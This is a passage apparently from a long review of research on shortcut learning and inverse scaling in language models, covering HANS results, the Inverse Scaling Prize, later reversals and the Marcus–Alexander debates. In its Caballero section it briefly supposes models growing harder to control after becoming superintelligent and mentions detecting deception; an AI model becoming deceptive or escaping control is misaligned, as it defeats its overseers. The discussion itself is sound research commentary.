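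In the broadest test of prompted models on these shortcuts, *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used 3,000 examples for each of the three HANS heuristics and made three more test sets from MultiNLI. The first adds a statement with a negative word, such as "and green is not red", to the end of the hypothesis. The second adds phrases such as "and red is red" five times at various places. In the third, a program rewrites the premise in the style of the Bible. They tested eight models with and without three MultiNLI demonstrations, and with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

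Yuan and colleagues reported that larger models relied *more* on shortcuts unless they wrote out their reasoning. Their clearest evidence comes from Meta's Llama 2 with demonstrations but no written reasoning. Each cell gives accuracy on examples where the hypothesis follows from the premise, then on examples where it does not.

| Size | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
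| 7 billion | 66.5% / 75.3% | 53.3% / 59.5% | 55.9% / 33.1% |
| 13 billion | 97.5% / 48.5% | 87.3% / 12.4% | 92.4% / 12.1% |
| 70 billion | 100.0% / 3.6% | 99.8% / 3.1% | 99.6% / 1.6% |

The largest model behaves just like BERT did in 2019, although nobody had fine-tuned it on MultiNLI for this test. Neither prompting nor size removed the heuristics in this test.

Two details weaken the general claim. First, the 7-billion-parameter model was already close to guessing on two of the heuristics, averaging 56% on subsequence and 45% on constituent across entailed and non-entailed items, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The largest model did clearly worse overall only on lexical overlap, where it scored 52% against the 7-billion model's 71%. Second, the trend disappears without demonstrations. The 13-billion model was the worst on two of the three heuristics, scoring 0.8% on non-entailed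 constituent items, while the 70-billion model did better than the 7-billion one on both. In the newer Llama 3, also without demonstrations, the larger model was better on lexical overlap, about level on subsequence and worse on constituent, where it rejected only 11.1% of the false hypotheses.

With demonstrations, written reasoning raised the large Llama 2's accuracy on the non-entailed items from under 4% to 66.2%, 54.0% and 38.4%, but somewhat lowered its accuracy on the entailed ones. The model already contained the relevant knowledge but had not used it when giving short answers. Written reasoning can also follow the shortcut, though. Given "The judge knew the lawyer thanked the actor", one model wrote that the judge therefore knew the lawyer, and answered "entailment". MT-NLG had done worst on sentences of this type.

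The study bears most directly on Smith's second conclusion in an experiment with GPT-3.5. Yuan and colleagues compared demonstrations from MultiNLI with demonstrations from the shortcut test sets themselves. Averaged over both kinds of item, GPT-3.5 scored as follows:

| Demonstrations | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 58% | 54% |
| Three from MultiNLI | 66% | 57% | 53% |
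| Three from the shortcut sets | 88% | 69% | 59% |

Three MultiNLI examples raised GPT-3.5's score on MultiNLI by five points and lowered its score on lexical overlap by 11, a smaller version of the effect that fine-tuning had on RoBERTa. Examples that matched the test helped on every heuristic, as Smith and colleagues had found. Yuan and colleagues wrote that even matching examples left the model worse than no examples, but this is true only for the non-entailed subsequence and constituent items. A model can get those items right by answering "no" or "neutral" too often, and GPT-3.5 did tend towards "neutral" on ordinary questions.

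GPT-4 did far better, averaging about 90% on the HANS items in all four prompt styles. McCoy's crowd workers had averaged 76%, and the three linguists 97%. GPT-4 rejected nearly every false lexical overlap hypothesis, but only 61% to 74% of the false subsequence ones. Bowman's warning about generalizing from weaker models applies here too, since in the same study and with the same prompts, Llama 2's results resembled BERT's and GPT-4's did not. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) tested whether in-context learning depends on syntax or on superficial cues, and also found large differences between models of the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 families.

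Even GPT-4 scored lower on the other three test sets. Without demonstrations or written reasoning, it scored 85.6% on the original MultiNLI questions, 70.0% in Bible style, 67.4% with the repeated phrases and 54.3% with the added negatives. The last figure is hard to interpret. Yuan and colleagues reasoned that adding a statement that is true in every case can't change whether the hypothesis follows. But a careful reader might well answer that a premise about quotations in a book doesn't settle whether green is red, and call the pair neutral. One of the added phrases, "and history never change", isn't a logical truth. GPT-4 did answer "contradiction" more often on this set, as the old shortcut about negation predicts, so the drop probably comes partly from the shortcut and partly from the odd wording.

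### HANS scores from 2026

Researchers still use HANS, often to test small models. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with ordinary fine-tuning scores 52.4% overall, and between 1% and 10% on the non-entailed items for each heuristic. This result reproduces McCoy's finding seven years later but does not show how newer systems perform.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) provides a more informative score. It tests a prompted Gemma 3 with one billion weights on HANS, and the model scores 52.3%, close to chance. Google released this model six years after GPT-2, which is of similar size. Six years of better data and training methods had therefore not been enough for a model of this size to do well on HANS, which makes it more likely that MT-NLG's advantage over GPT-2 came partly from its size. When the researchers multiplied the signal from a few attention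 heads by 1.5, accuracy rose to 54.9%. They had linked these parts of the network to a particular kind of long-distance grammatical relation. If the gain is real, even this small model has some grammatical information that its answers don't fully use, as McCoy's team had suspected of BERT.

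## Ethan Caballero and the search for tasks that scale makes worse

If models get worse at a task as they grow, advocates of scaling can't blame the failure on a model's small size. One reason to expect such inverse scaling is that larger models are better at finding patterns, some of which may be spurious. Brown and colleagues had raised this worry about fine-tuning, and Sagawa's team had found a case of it in image classifiers.

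### Caballero's definition of alignment

In 2022 Ethan Caballero was a master's student at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and an outspoken advocate of scaling. He had published on out-of-distribution generalization and robustness, so he was more likely than most advocates to know the work on shortcuts. He explained his views that year in *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*, an interview on the podcast The Inside View.

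Caballero distinguished upstream performance, the loss that training reduces, from downstream performance, any measure people care about, such as accuracy on a benchmark. He said downstream measures that improve steadily with scale are usually called capabilities, while those that may not improve are often called alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. In his words, "all alignment is inverse scaling problems". The host objected that failing to improve is different from getting worse. Caballero replied that he meant anything that doesn't improve at every step, including a measure that rises for a long time and then drops. He imagined models becoming easier to control until they were superintelligent, and harder to control after that.

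A shortcut that grew stronger with scale would count as an alignment problem under this definition, but neither Caballero nor the host mentioned shortcuts, dataset artifacts or HANS. They came closest when the host asked whether a robot trained on YouTube videos would be "shocked by the real world". Caballero thought not, because "there's like everything on YouTube", and a model would infer its context as GPT-3 does. This is the argument from broad data, and he gave no evidence for it. It addresses situations missing from the training data, but not misleading cues present throughout it.

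He also complained that many conference papers propose methods that help small models without testing whether those methods would still help a model with a trillion weights. Bowman had made a similar complaint about research on old models, but sampled papers to support it.

Caballero's most useful point, which he credited to Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt, was that the hard part is finding the right downstream test, since nobody can plot a trend in deception without a way to detect it. The same is true of shortcuts, which ordinary benchmarks had missed and HANS had revealed, though Caballero did not make this connection.

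Later in 2022 he proposed a formula for trends that change direction, which he called a broken neural scaling law:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

Here x is the quantity being scaled, such as the number of weights, and y is the measure of performance. Each dᵢ gives the position of a break in the curve, cᵢ the change in slope there, and fᵢ how gradual the break is. A researcher can forecast a gradual break from smaller models, but forecasting a sharp one requires a very large number of training runs just before it. The formula describes only the shape of a curve, so it can't show whether a shortcut caused a decline.

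### A contest for inverse scaling

NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* offered a grand prize of $100,000, and another $150,000 in smaller prizes, for important tasks on which larger language models perform worse. One of the two contacts was Samuel Bowman, who had criticized the use of outdated evidence. The contest ran from June 27 to October 27, 2022, and drew more than 80 distinct submissions, according to *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners*.

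Entrants had to supply at least 300 examples, an argument for the task's importance, and a plot of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed. The organisers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, to rule out tasks that only exploited a quirk of GPT-3. They also had crowd workers answer a sample of each winning task, because incorrect answer labels can create inverse scaling. The workers agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time on every task.

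Eleven tasks won third prizes of $5,000. The organisers gave no second or grand prize, largely because the entries had not shown convincingly that the failures would matter in practice. The contest showed that inverse scaling exists, but not how common it is, because entrants looked for it and the organisers selected for it.

The organisers' paper on the results, *Inverse Scaling*, sorted the eleven tasks by probable cause. In four, models seemed to repeat memorized text instead of following the instructions in the prompt. In another four, they did an easier task that resembled the real one, for example by ignoring the "not" in "A beagle is not a type of". In one, they seemed to make logical errors that people also make. The remaining two were "spurious few-shot" tasks, whose demonstrations are all correct but share a pattern that misleads the model on the final question. These two bear most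 directly on the claim that few-shot prompting reduces the risk of shortcuts. Smith and colleagues had already found that MT-NLG's HANS score depended on the choice of demonstrations.

### Hindsight Neglect

An anonymous entrant called "The Floating Droid" submitted the better known of the two, Hindsight Neglect. Each prompt contains ten solved questions about bets. In one, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5. He plays and loses $900. Did he make the right decision? The answer is no, because the bet's expected value, its average result over many plays, is negative:

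0.91 × (−900) + 0.09 × 5 = −$818.55

In another example, David has a 30% chance of losing $5 and a 70% chance of winning $250, and he wins. The expected value is +$173.50, so the answer is yes. In all ten examples, the player wins if the expected value is positive and loses if it is negative. A model could therefore answer all ten correctly just by checking whether the player won.

In the final question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, an expected loss of $46.70, but he happens to win. Every test item has this kind of mismatch between outcome and expected value, so a model that guesses scores about 50%, one that judges by the outcome scores 0%, and one that judges by expected value scores 100%. A score far below 50% is therefore evidence that the model is using the shortcut, not just that it is weak at the task.

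All the model series started near 50% and fell below it at around 10²² training operations, roughly the amount used for a GPT-3 model with 7 billion weights. The decline was strong in the DeepMind and Anthropic models. Anthropic's models of every size also got worse as they trained on more text. Gwern's argument was about rules for predicting the training text, where continuing a pattern usually works, so this result does not refute it. But it means that a better predictor of text can use a shortcut that a worse one misses.

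Some readers of *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the post announcing the first winners, doubted that the models were making a mistake. One argued that the demonstrations fit both rules and that most people would probably judge by the outcome. The organisers replied that crowd workers had agreed with every official answer they checked, but conceded that many people would probably get the task wrong and that clearer instructions might help. The demonstrations are ambiguous, but any shortcut fits the examples it was learned from, just as the word "not" often predicts the right label in MultiNLI.

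Another reader pointed out that the small models were guessing rather than calculating expected values, and that the larger models had progressed to using a rule, though it was the wrong one.

### The trend reverses

A third reader noticed a kink in many of the curves and wondered whether larger models would do better. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this with PaLM, a Google model whose largest version was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. The table gives accuracy on Hindsight Neglect by number of weights. For the second and third rows, they put a solved example before the question, so the prompt included one bet whose outcome did not match its expected value.

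| Prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| With a solved item, answer only | 54.0% | 14.0% | 61.3% | 86.7% |
| With a solved item and its reasoning | 54.9% | 56.5% | 90.8% | 97.1% |

On the original prompt, the 1-billion-parameter and 62-billion-parameter models scored almost the same, but probably for different reasons. When prompted to write out their reasoning, the 62-billion model got 90.8% right and the 1-billion model stayed near chance. So the larger model could evaluate a bet but often didn't when it answered directly. The counterexample alone raised its score by 16.5 points, while the 8-billion model's score fell by 6. Evidence against the outcome rule may not help a model that can't do the calculation.

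OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) then documented a sharper reversal. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4. OpenAI gave this as an example of an ability that is hard to predict, although it had accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The result illustrates Caballero's distinction between upstream performance (here, loss) and downstream performance (here, accuracy on the task).

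PaLM is better evidence than GPT-4 that scale caused the reversal. PaLM's four versions belong to one series, although the smallest trained on much less text. Google had also published PaLM before the contest opened, so it could not have trained on the contest's tasks. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training data.

The other spurious few-shot task, Repetitive Algebra, also supports the advocates' case. Its first nine demonstrations have the same answer as the final question, and the tenth has a different one. In some model series, larger models did worse, apparently because they copied the answer from the last demonstration. But PaLM improved with each increase in size, from 22.0% to 90.6%, and GPT-4 was nearly perfect.

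The other nine tasks give less support. Wei and colleagues counted six of the eleven tasks as U-shaped, meaning that accuracy fell and then rose again:

| Task | Smallest PaLM | Lowest score | Largest PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7% | 20.0% | 88.3% |
| Rounding to significant figures | 40.8% | 26.8% | 59.9% |
| Repeating a sentence that contains an error | 92.6% | 72.8% | 82.7% |
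| Drawing a logical inference | 100.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% |
| Answering negated questions | 43.7% | 29.0% | 40.0% |
| Changing the end of a famous quote | 54.6% | 31.0% | 40.2% |

The largest model beat the smallest on only two of the six tasks. Performance on four more tasks still fell with scale, although adding one solved example made those trends U-shaped or flat. The 100% score on the logic task is misleading because the correct answer is always "yes", so a model can score perfectly just by favoring that word.

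GPT-4 also did badly on the famous quotes, scoring below chance and below every GPT-3 model. In one example, the model must complete a quote so that it ends in "heavy". The quote begins "Absence makes the heart grow", and the choices are "heavy" and "fonder". The misleading pattern here comes from the pretraining text rather than the demonstrations, which is the exception that Brown and colleagues had allowed for.

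### What the reversal leaves open

Wei and colleagues suggested that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. In Hindsight Neglect, the distractor is telling who won the bet, and the real task is evaluating the bet itself. In their account, a small model can do neither, a medium one can do only the distractor, and a large one can ignore who won and evaluate the bet. They called this explanation speculative and did not test it.

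If they are right, every model does worse than a smaller one on some tasks, those where it can find the cue but can't yet do the task itself. A larger model would overcome the problem on one task but have it again on a harder one. GPT-4's results on HANS in *DecodingTrust* fit this account, since GPT-4 followed the misleading demonstrations mainly on sentences it already handled badly.

A high score also can't show that a model has stopped using the shortcut. Suppose a model evaluates the bet correctly on a share *p* of the items. On the rest, it goes by the outcome a share *q* of the time and otherwise guesses. Its accuracy is then:

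accuracy = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)/2

The largest PaLM could have scored 88.3% by evaluating 88.3% of the bets and taking the shortcut of judging by the outcome on the rest (*q* = 1), or by evaluating 76.6% and guessing on the rest (*q* = 0). Hindsight Neglect scores can't distinguish these possibilities because, unlike HANS, the task has no items where the shortcut gives the right answer. On such items, a model of the first kind would score 100% and one of the second kind 88.3%.

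### Inverse scaling in newer models

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still uses Hindsight Neglect as an example of inverse scaling, more than three years after GPT-4 reversed the trend by getting the task entirely right.

Researchers still find new cases of inverse scaling, but not all of them involve spurious cues. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which models with up to 10 billion weights beat larger ones by an average of 28.4 points. The gap is this large partly because the problems were chosen from those where small models did better. As the title says, limiting the length of answers reverses the ranking, so the larger models seem to do worse because their answers are too long.

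Since 2024, developers have also scaled the amount of reasoning a model writes before it answers. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked whether more reasoning can make answers worse. More reasoning mostly did not worsen answers on the contest's tasks, so they wrote new ones and tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1.

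One of the new tasks directly concerns spurious features. The model predicts a student's grade from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study time is by far the best predictor, with a 0.73 correlation with real grades. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study time. As its reasoning got longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse, but the other models gave mixed results, and one improved. With 8 or 16 solved examples in the prompt, the decline disappeared in every model except o3-mini. The researchers chose the students in these examples at random, and the examples steered models away from a spurious rule, unlike those in Hindsight Neglect, which had taught models one.

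In another task, models had to say how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, with irrelevant statements about probability added to the question. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer. When the researchers let DeepSeek R1 choose how long to reason, its accuracy with five such statements fell from 70% to 30% as its answers got longer, possibly because the model was already confused when it gave the longer answers. R1 showed no such drop when the researchers set the length.

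Gema and colleagues also disguised trivial questions as famous puzzles. In one prompt, they gave the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The models often recognized the birthday paradox and tried to solve that instead. With a set reasoning budget, o3 did better when the researchers added more irrelevant text, apparently because it made the puzzle harder to recognize.

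## Gwern and Scott Alexander rerun the prompts that models had failed

Some of the sceptics' evidence came from everyday questions rather than benchmarks. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published lists of questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had answered absurdly. Gwern replied that a better prompt often produced the right answer, and the blogger Scott Alexander put the same questions to a newer model.

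### The lists

Marcus published the GPT-2 list in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, January 2020). Given a prompt in which someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another, GPT-2 gave the total as "five trophies". It gave Greek as the likely language of a person from Athens, but Creole for a person from Mykonos and English for one from Hamburg. Marcus concluded that the knowledge such systems acquire is "superficial and unreliable", and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

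In August 2020 Marcus and Davis tested GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article for MIT Technology Review. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything wrong, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." They argued that phrases like "you can't smell anything" and "so you drink it" often come before a poisoning, and that GPT-3 had responded to these cues without accounting for what grape juice is.

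Marcus and Davis published the full results in a supplement, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, which lists 157 tests, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They called these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had designed the questions to be hard and had thrown out any that AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game running on a version of GPT-3, answered sensibly. The list therefore shows that GPT-3 made such mistakes, but not how often.

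### Gwern's maxim

Gwern replied in notes on GPT-3 that he began in June 2020, under the heading "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". He argued that a right answer shows that the model has the knowledge, but a wrong one may be the tester's fault, so what matters is "whether any prompt works". He compared this to an IQ test, which is hard to ace by accident but easy to fail on purpose.

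Gwern gave several reasons why a model might fail at something it can do, one of which is the wording of the prompt. A model that continues text has to infer what kind of text it is reading, and a short question could be the start of an exam, a joke or a piece of spam. In his view, if a user asks how many eyes a horse has and GPT-3 starts a knock-knock joke, the user should change the prompt. He noted that in OpenAI's paper GPT-3 had scored below chance on a benchmark for judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and better prompts raised its score above 70%. In translation from French, OpenAI's prompt with ten solved examples did worse than a plain prompt with none, apparently because GPT-3 continued the examples as if they were a story.

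Another reason is the way a program draws text from the model. GPT-3 assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how the program chooses among them. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, it picks unlikely tokens more often, which suits fiction but makes little sense for a question with one right answer. Another setting, "best of", generates several complete answers and keeps the one with the highest overall probability under the model. Gwern found that this ranking helped with tricky questions. Since the ranking uses only the model's probabilities, any improvement comes from information in the model rather than from the user's knowledge.

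Marcus and Davis's supplement shows how much temperature could matter. Summers-Stay ran most prompts twice, at temperature 0 and again at 0.7. Of the first 21 different prompts he ran both ways, GPT-3 succeeded on 14 at temperature 0 and only 2 at 0.7. Many of the answers at 0.7 began well and then drifted off topic. But temperature doesn't explain every failure, because GPT-3 answered "You are now dead" at temperature 0.

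The maxim is right that failure and success are not equally informative, but "whether any prompt works" is too lenient a standard for questions with few possible answers. A model that guesses at random between two options has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten rewordings. The comparison with an IQ test has the same problem, since a person can't ace a whole test by luck but can easily guess one answer. A tester who finds a successful prompt has to try it on new questions before concluding that the model has the ability.

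Gwern accepted that a failure could be evidence, but he wanted critics to try several approaches and look at the model's probabilities before declaring a task impossible. When he did this himself with a parity task (deciding whether a count is odd or even), GPT-3 gave the two answers almost exactly equal probability however many examples he added. He took this as a sign that it was learning nothing from them.

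Marcus and Davis had anticipated the argument about wording. They showed that GPT-3 got the grape juice question right when the prompt introduced it as a question about dangerous mixtures and offered two options, dangerous and safe. They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. This is a fair complaint about reliability, and it matters to anyone who asks the model a question they can't already answer. Their example also doesn't establish that the rewording revealed any knowledge, because they reported no result for bleach in the same format, and GPT-3 might have answered "safe" to everything.

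### Alexander's retest

Gwern and others soon put Marcus's GPT-2 questions to GPT-3. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a LessWrong post, reports that GPT-3 handled all the questions the author tried. The author first told the model it was talking to Stephen Hawking, a very smart man who answers correctly, so this rerun changed the prompt as well as the model.

Alexander kept Marcus's wording. In June 2022, in *My Bet*, he described a cycle in which someone releases a model, a critic (usually Marcus) finds simple tasks it fails, and a larger model then does those tasks. To illustrate it, he gave nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and six that the original GPT-3 had failed to OpenAI's latest version of GPT-3. These are some of the results:

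| Prompt, shortened | Older model | Newer GPT-3 | Alexander's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then another | "five trophies" | "three" | Right |
| I left my keys in a pub and went home. My keys are now | "on that old genie" | "in my purse" | Wrong |
| The dining table is wider than the doorway, so you will have to | Remove the door and saw it in half | Remove the table's legs | Right |
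| Don't get Jack a top. He has a top. He will | "get a top" | "like a bottom" | Wrong |

He counted between five and seven of the nine answers to the GPT-2 prompts as correct, depending on how strict the marking was, and four and a half of the six answers to the GPT-3 prompts. He gave half a point for the prompt about a lawyer with stained trousers and a clean bathing suit. The newer model had the lawyer wear the bathing suit to court, but added that this would not normally be appropriate.

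Alexander thought some of the remaining "errors" were reasonable. The model completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", and he pointed out that an American who mentions being fluent in a language probably doesn't mean English. When he asked instead for the first language of someone from Trenton, the model's answer was English. It also placed the keys on the table in the bar when he turned the sentence about them into a direct question.

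Alexander also checked whether OpenAI had added the right answers by hand. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (March 2022) had quoted OpenAI's statement that about 40 contractors labelled data for training InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, and inferred that they were cleaning up its answers manually. For each prompt, Alexander tried a conceptually similar one and concluded that OpenAI had not cheated. He did not publish these extra prompts. The check is a reasonable guard against memorized answers, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a similar prompt usually contains similar cues.

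The retest is also weak evidence about the effect of size. Alexander called the newer model bigger, but Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, which had received the additional training with labelled data. Its improvement over the 2020 GPT-3 could have come from that training. The GPT-2 prompts give stronger evidence for size, since GPT-3 was far larger than GPT-2.

### The whole list, two years later

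Alexander had retested only failures. In response, Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, ran 80 of their prompts on a newer version, text-davinci-002, including some that GPT-3 had got right in 2020. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%. They agreed that the new model gave fewer bizarre answers and stayed on topic better, but it failed some questions that GPT-3 had answered correctly in 2020. For example, if six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, there are seven frogs. GPT-3 gave that answer in 2020, but text-davinci-002 answered five.

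They pointed out that a test made up of old failures can detect improvement but not deterioration. It can even show improvement where there is none. Suppose a model answers each of 100 prompts correctly half the time, at random. A critic runs it once and publishes the 50 failures. If someone reruns the same model on those 50, it will get about 25 right. Something like this affected Alexander's results. Of the six GPT-3 prompts, the ones about the dining table and about stirring lemonade with a cigarette are among his four clear successes. The supplement shows that the 2020 model had already answered both acceptably at its other temperature setting.

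Davis and Marcus's comparison has a flaw that works the other way. Their 2020 figure combines results at temperature 0 and at 0.7, while they ran the 2022 model only at 0.7, where the older model had done far worse. On the same 21 prompts as before, the comparison looks like this:

| Model | Temperature | Successes out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 0 | 14 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 0.7 | 2 |
| GPT-3, 2022 | 0.7 | 8 |

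At the same temperature, successes rose from 2 to 8, a much bigger improvement than five percentage points. The comparison is rough, because the other sampling settings differed and these prompts come from the top of the list. The marking was also strict, and suggesting a fork for cold soup counted as a failure. Still, on these prompts the choice of temperature in 2020 made a bigger difference than two years of development, which supports Gwern's warning about settings and makes both sides' scores hard to interpret.

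### Examples and classes of failure

Marcus mainly objected that Alexander had tested the wrong thing. In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, he accepted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given question correctly. But he and Davis had offered their questions as illustrations of general weaknesses in physical, social and other kinds of reasoning. He argued that the test should be whether those weaknesses persisted, not whether particular wording still caused an error. OpenAI might also have trained on the published questions, and nobody outside the company knew what was in the data.

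Marcus offered new failures as evidence that the weaknesses persisted. Davis told GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died the day before, asked when it would be alive again, and added "Let's think step by step", a phrase that had recently raised scores on some benchmarks. GPT-3's answer was that a new cow takes nine months to be born, so the cow would be alive in nine months at the earliest. Davis (2022) published further examples in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*. He described them as somewhat cherry-picked but said they represented most of the experiments he had run. Marcus offered to bet that, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis could find many more within a day.

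Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Both men agreed that critics would find new failures, but disagreed about what this would mean. New failures mean little by themselves, because even a rare error will appear if a critic tries enough questions. If a model gets one question in a hundred wrong, a critic who tries 300 will find about three mistakes, and if it gets one in a thousand wrong, a more patient critic will still find some. To show that a class of failure persists, the critic has to report how often it occurs on questions chosen without knowing the model's answers. Marcus partly conceded this when he predicted that GPT-4 might produce fewer "absolute howlers per attempt".

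Alexander's retest has the corresponding weakness, as he acknowledged. A model can come to answer every question on a list correctly and still lack the ability that the list was meant to illustrate. If someone updated ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, so that it no longer answered a mid-conversation "hello" with another "hello", it still wouldn't have anything like human intelligence. Alexander claimed only that none of Marcus's examples had identified a quality that GPT models would always lack.

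In his rejoinder, Alexander argued that this left Marcus without evidence that scaling was a dead end. GPT-2 had failed on many questions, and GPT-3, about a hundred times larger, had failed on fewer. He saw no sign that this trend would stop short of human ability. He also doubted that people have a distinct faculty for modelling the world that GPT lacks. A five-year-old he tested on Marcus's questions scored 73%, compared with 63% for GPT-3, and he thought the child would grow out of the mistakes without acquiring any new mechanism. One child is a very small sample, but the comparison illustrates that a silly mistake does not by itself show that a faculty is missing.

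Marcus answered in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift* that he had never claimed proof, but saw the failures of very expensive systems as evidence that researchers should consider alternatives. He put the probability that human-level AI would need a paradigm shift at 90%, while Alexander's forecasts implied 60%. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had asked him to name tasks that a hypothetical GPT-10 would still fail if it were only a larger GPT-3. Marcus replied that it could not read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters and their motives, and he promised to post a video admitting his error if it could. This prediction was more useful than another list of failures because Marcus specified in advance what would prove him wrong.

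On his blog, Aaronson also put the question to the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker separated the scientific question of whether people use language the way GPT-3 does from the engineering question of how to build better AI. On the scientific question, he saw nothing wrong with Marcus and Davis replacing their examples, since scientists always design sharper tests as they learn more. He noted that GPT-3 needed about half a trillion words of training, while children become fairly good at language in three years. He doubted that new versions would always avoid the blunders of earlier ones, but said that even if they did, this would not show that human language works like GPT.

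Pinker's distinction matters for the debate about shortcuts because a model could answer everyday questions as well as people do but arrive at the answers differently. On the scientific question, it also answers the complaint that sceptics move the goalposts. But it doesn't help much in forecasting what the next model will do, which requires both sides to agree on a test beforehand.

### The bet on pictures

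Alexander made a bet with a reader named Vitor about DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which tended to include everything a prompt mentioned but combine the pieces wrongly. Vitor thought that fixing this would require an actual internal model of the world. Alexander thought that a somewhat better language model would be enough.

They bet $100 on five prompts, including "a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick" and one for a raven in a library with a key in its mouth. On June 1, 2025, they would have the best available image model make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. Gwern would settle disagreements.

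*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* records the scores along the way:

| Date | Model | Prompts counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 |

In September 2022, three months after making the bet, Alexander announced that he had won because he judged that Imagen had got three of the five prompts right. Readers objected. Edwin Chen, head of the data-labelling company Surge, had his staff grade the pictures, and they accepted only one, a cat in a top hat. The llama had no clear bell on its tail, and the farmer didn't look much like a farmer. Alexander withdrew the claim. In 2025, GPT-4o got all five prompts right at the first attempt, and Gwern ruled that Alexander had won. Alexander published the result on July 8.

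The terms of the bet were lenient. A model that gets a scene right only one time in ten has a 65% chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten. The bet, much like Gwern's maxim, was therefore about whether a model can ever succeed. But GPT-4o succeeded on the first attempt every time, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The prompts were also well chosen in one respect, because they asked for unlikely combinations. A model that relied on plausibility would put the lipstick on the astronaut, as DALL-E 2 had done.

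In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but denied that image models had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also reported a failure, on an image of a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key. Marcus also said that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2 and had correctly drawn a scientist in a nightclub holding up a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. That prompt was new, which suggests that the improvement was not limited to the published prompts.

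The result counts against Vitor's prediction that the problem would persist without some deeper change, at least for scenes of this complexity. It can't show whether model size was responsible, because GPT-4o differs from DALL-E 2 in much more than parameter count.

### Why a corrected answer can still come from a shortcut

A right answer after a rewording shows that the model can produce that answer, but the model may have used a shortcut. The new wording could supply a cue, or the model could favor an answer that happens to be right. To tell the difference, a tester needs a second version of the question that keeps the cue but changes the right answer, as in HANS.

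Marcus and Davis's lists contain something close to this by accident. Four of their prompts differ only in what the thirsty person pours into the cranberry juice. These are GPT-3's answers, with their verdicts:

| Added to the juice | GPT-3 in 2020, temperature 0 | GPT-3 in 2022, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Bleach | You are in the hospital (success) | You taste it and spit it out (success) |
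| Suntan lotion | You are in the hospital (success) | No effect, unless you are allergic (failure) |
| Lubricant | You are in a hospital bed (success) | You gag and spit it out (success) |
| Grape juice | You are dead (failure) | It will probably be fine (flawed) |

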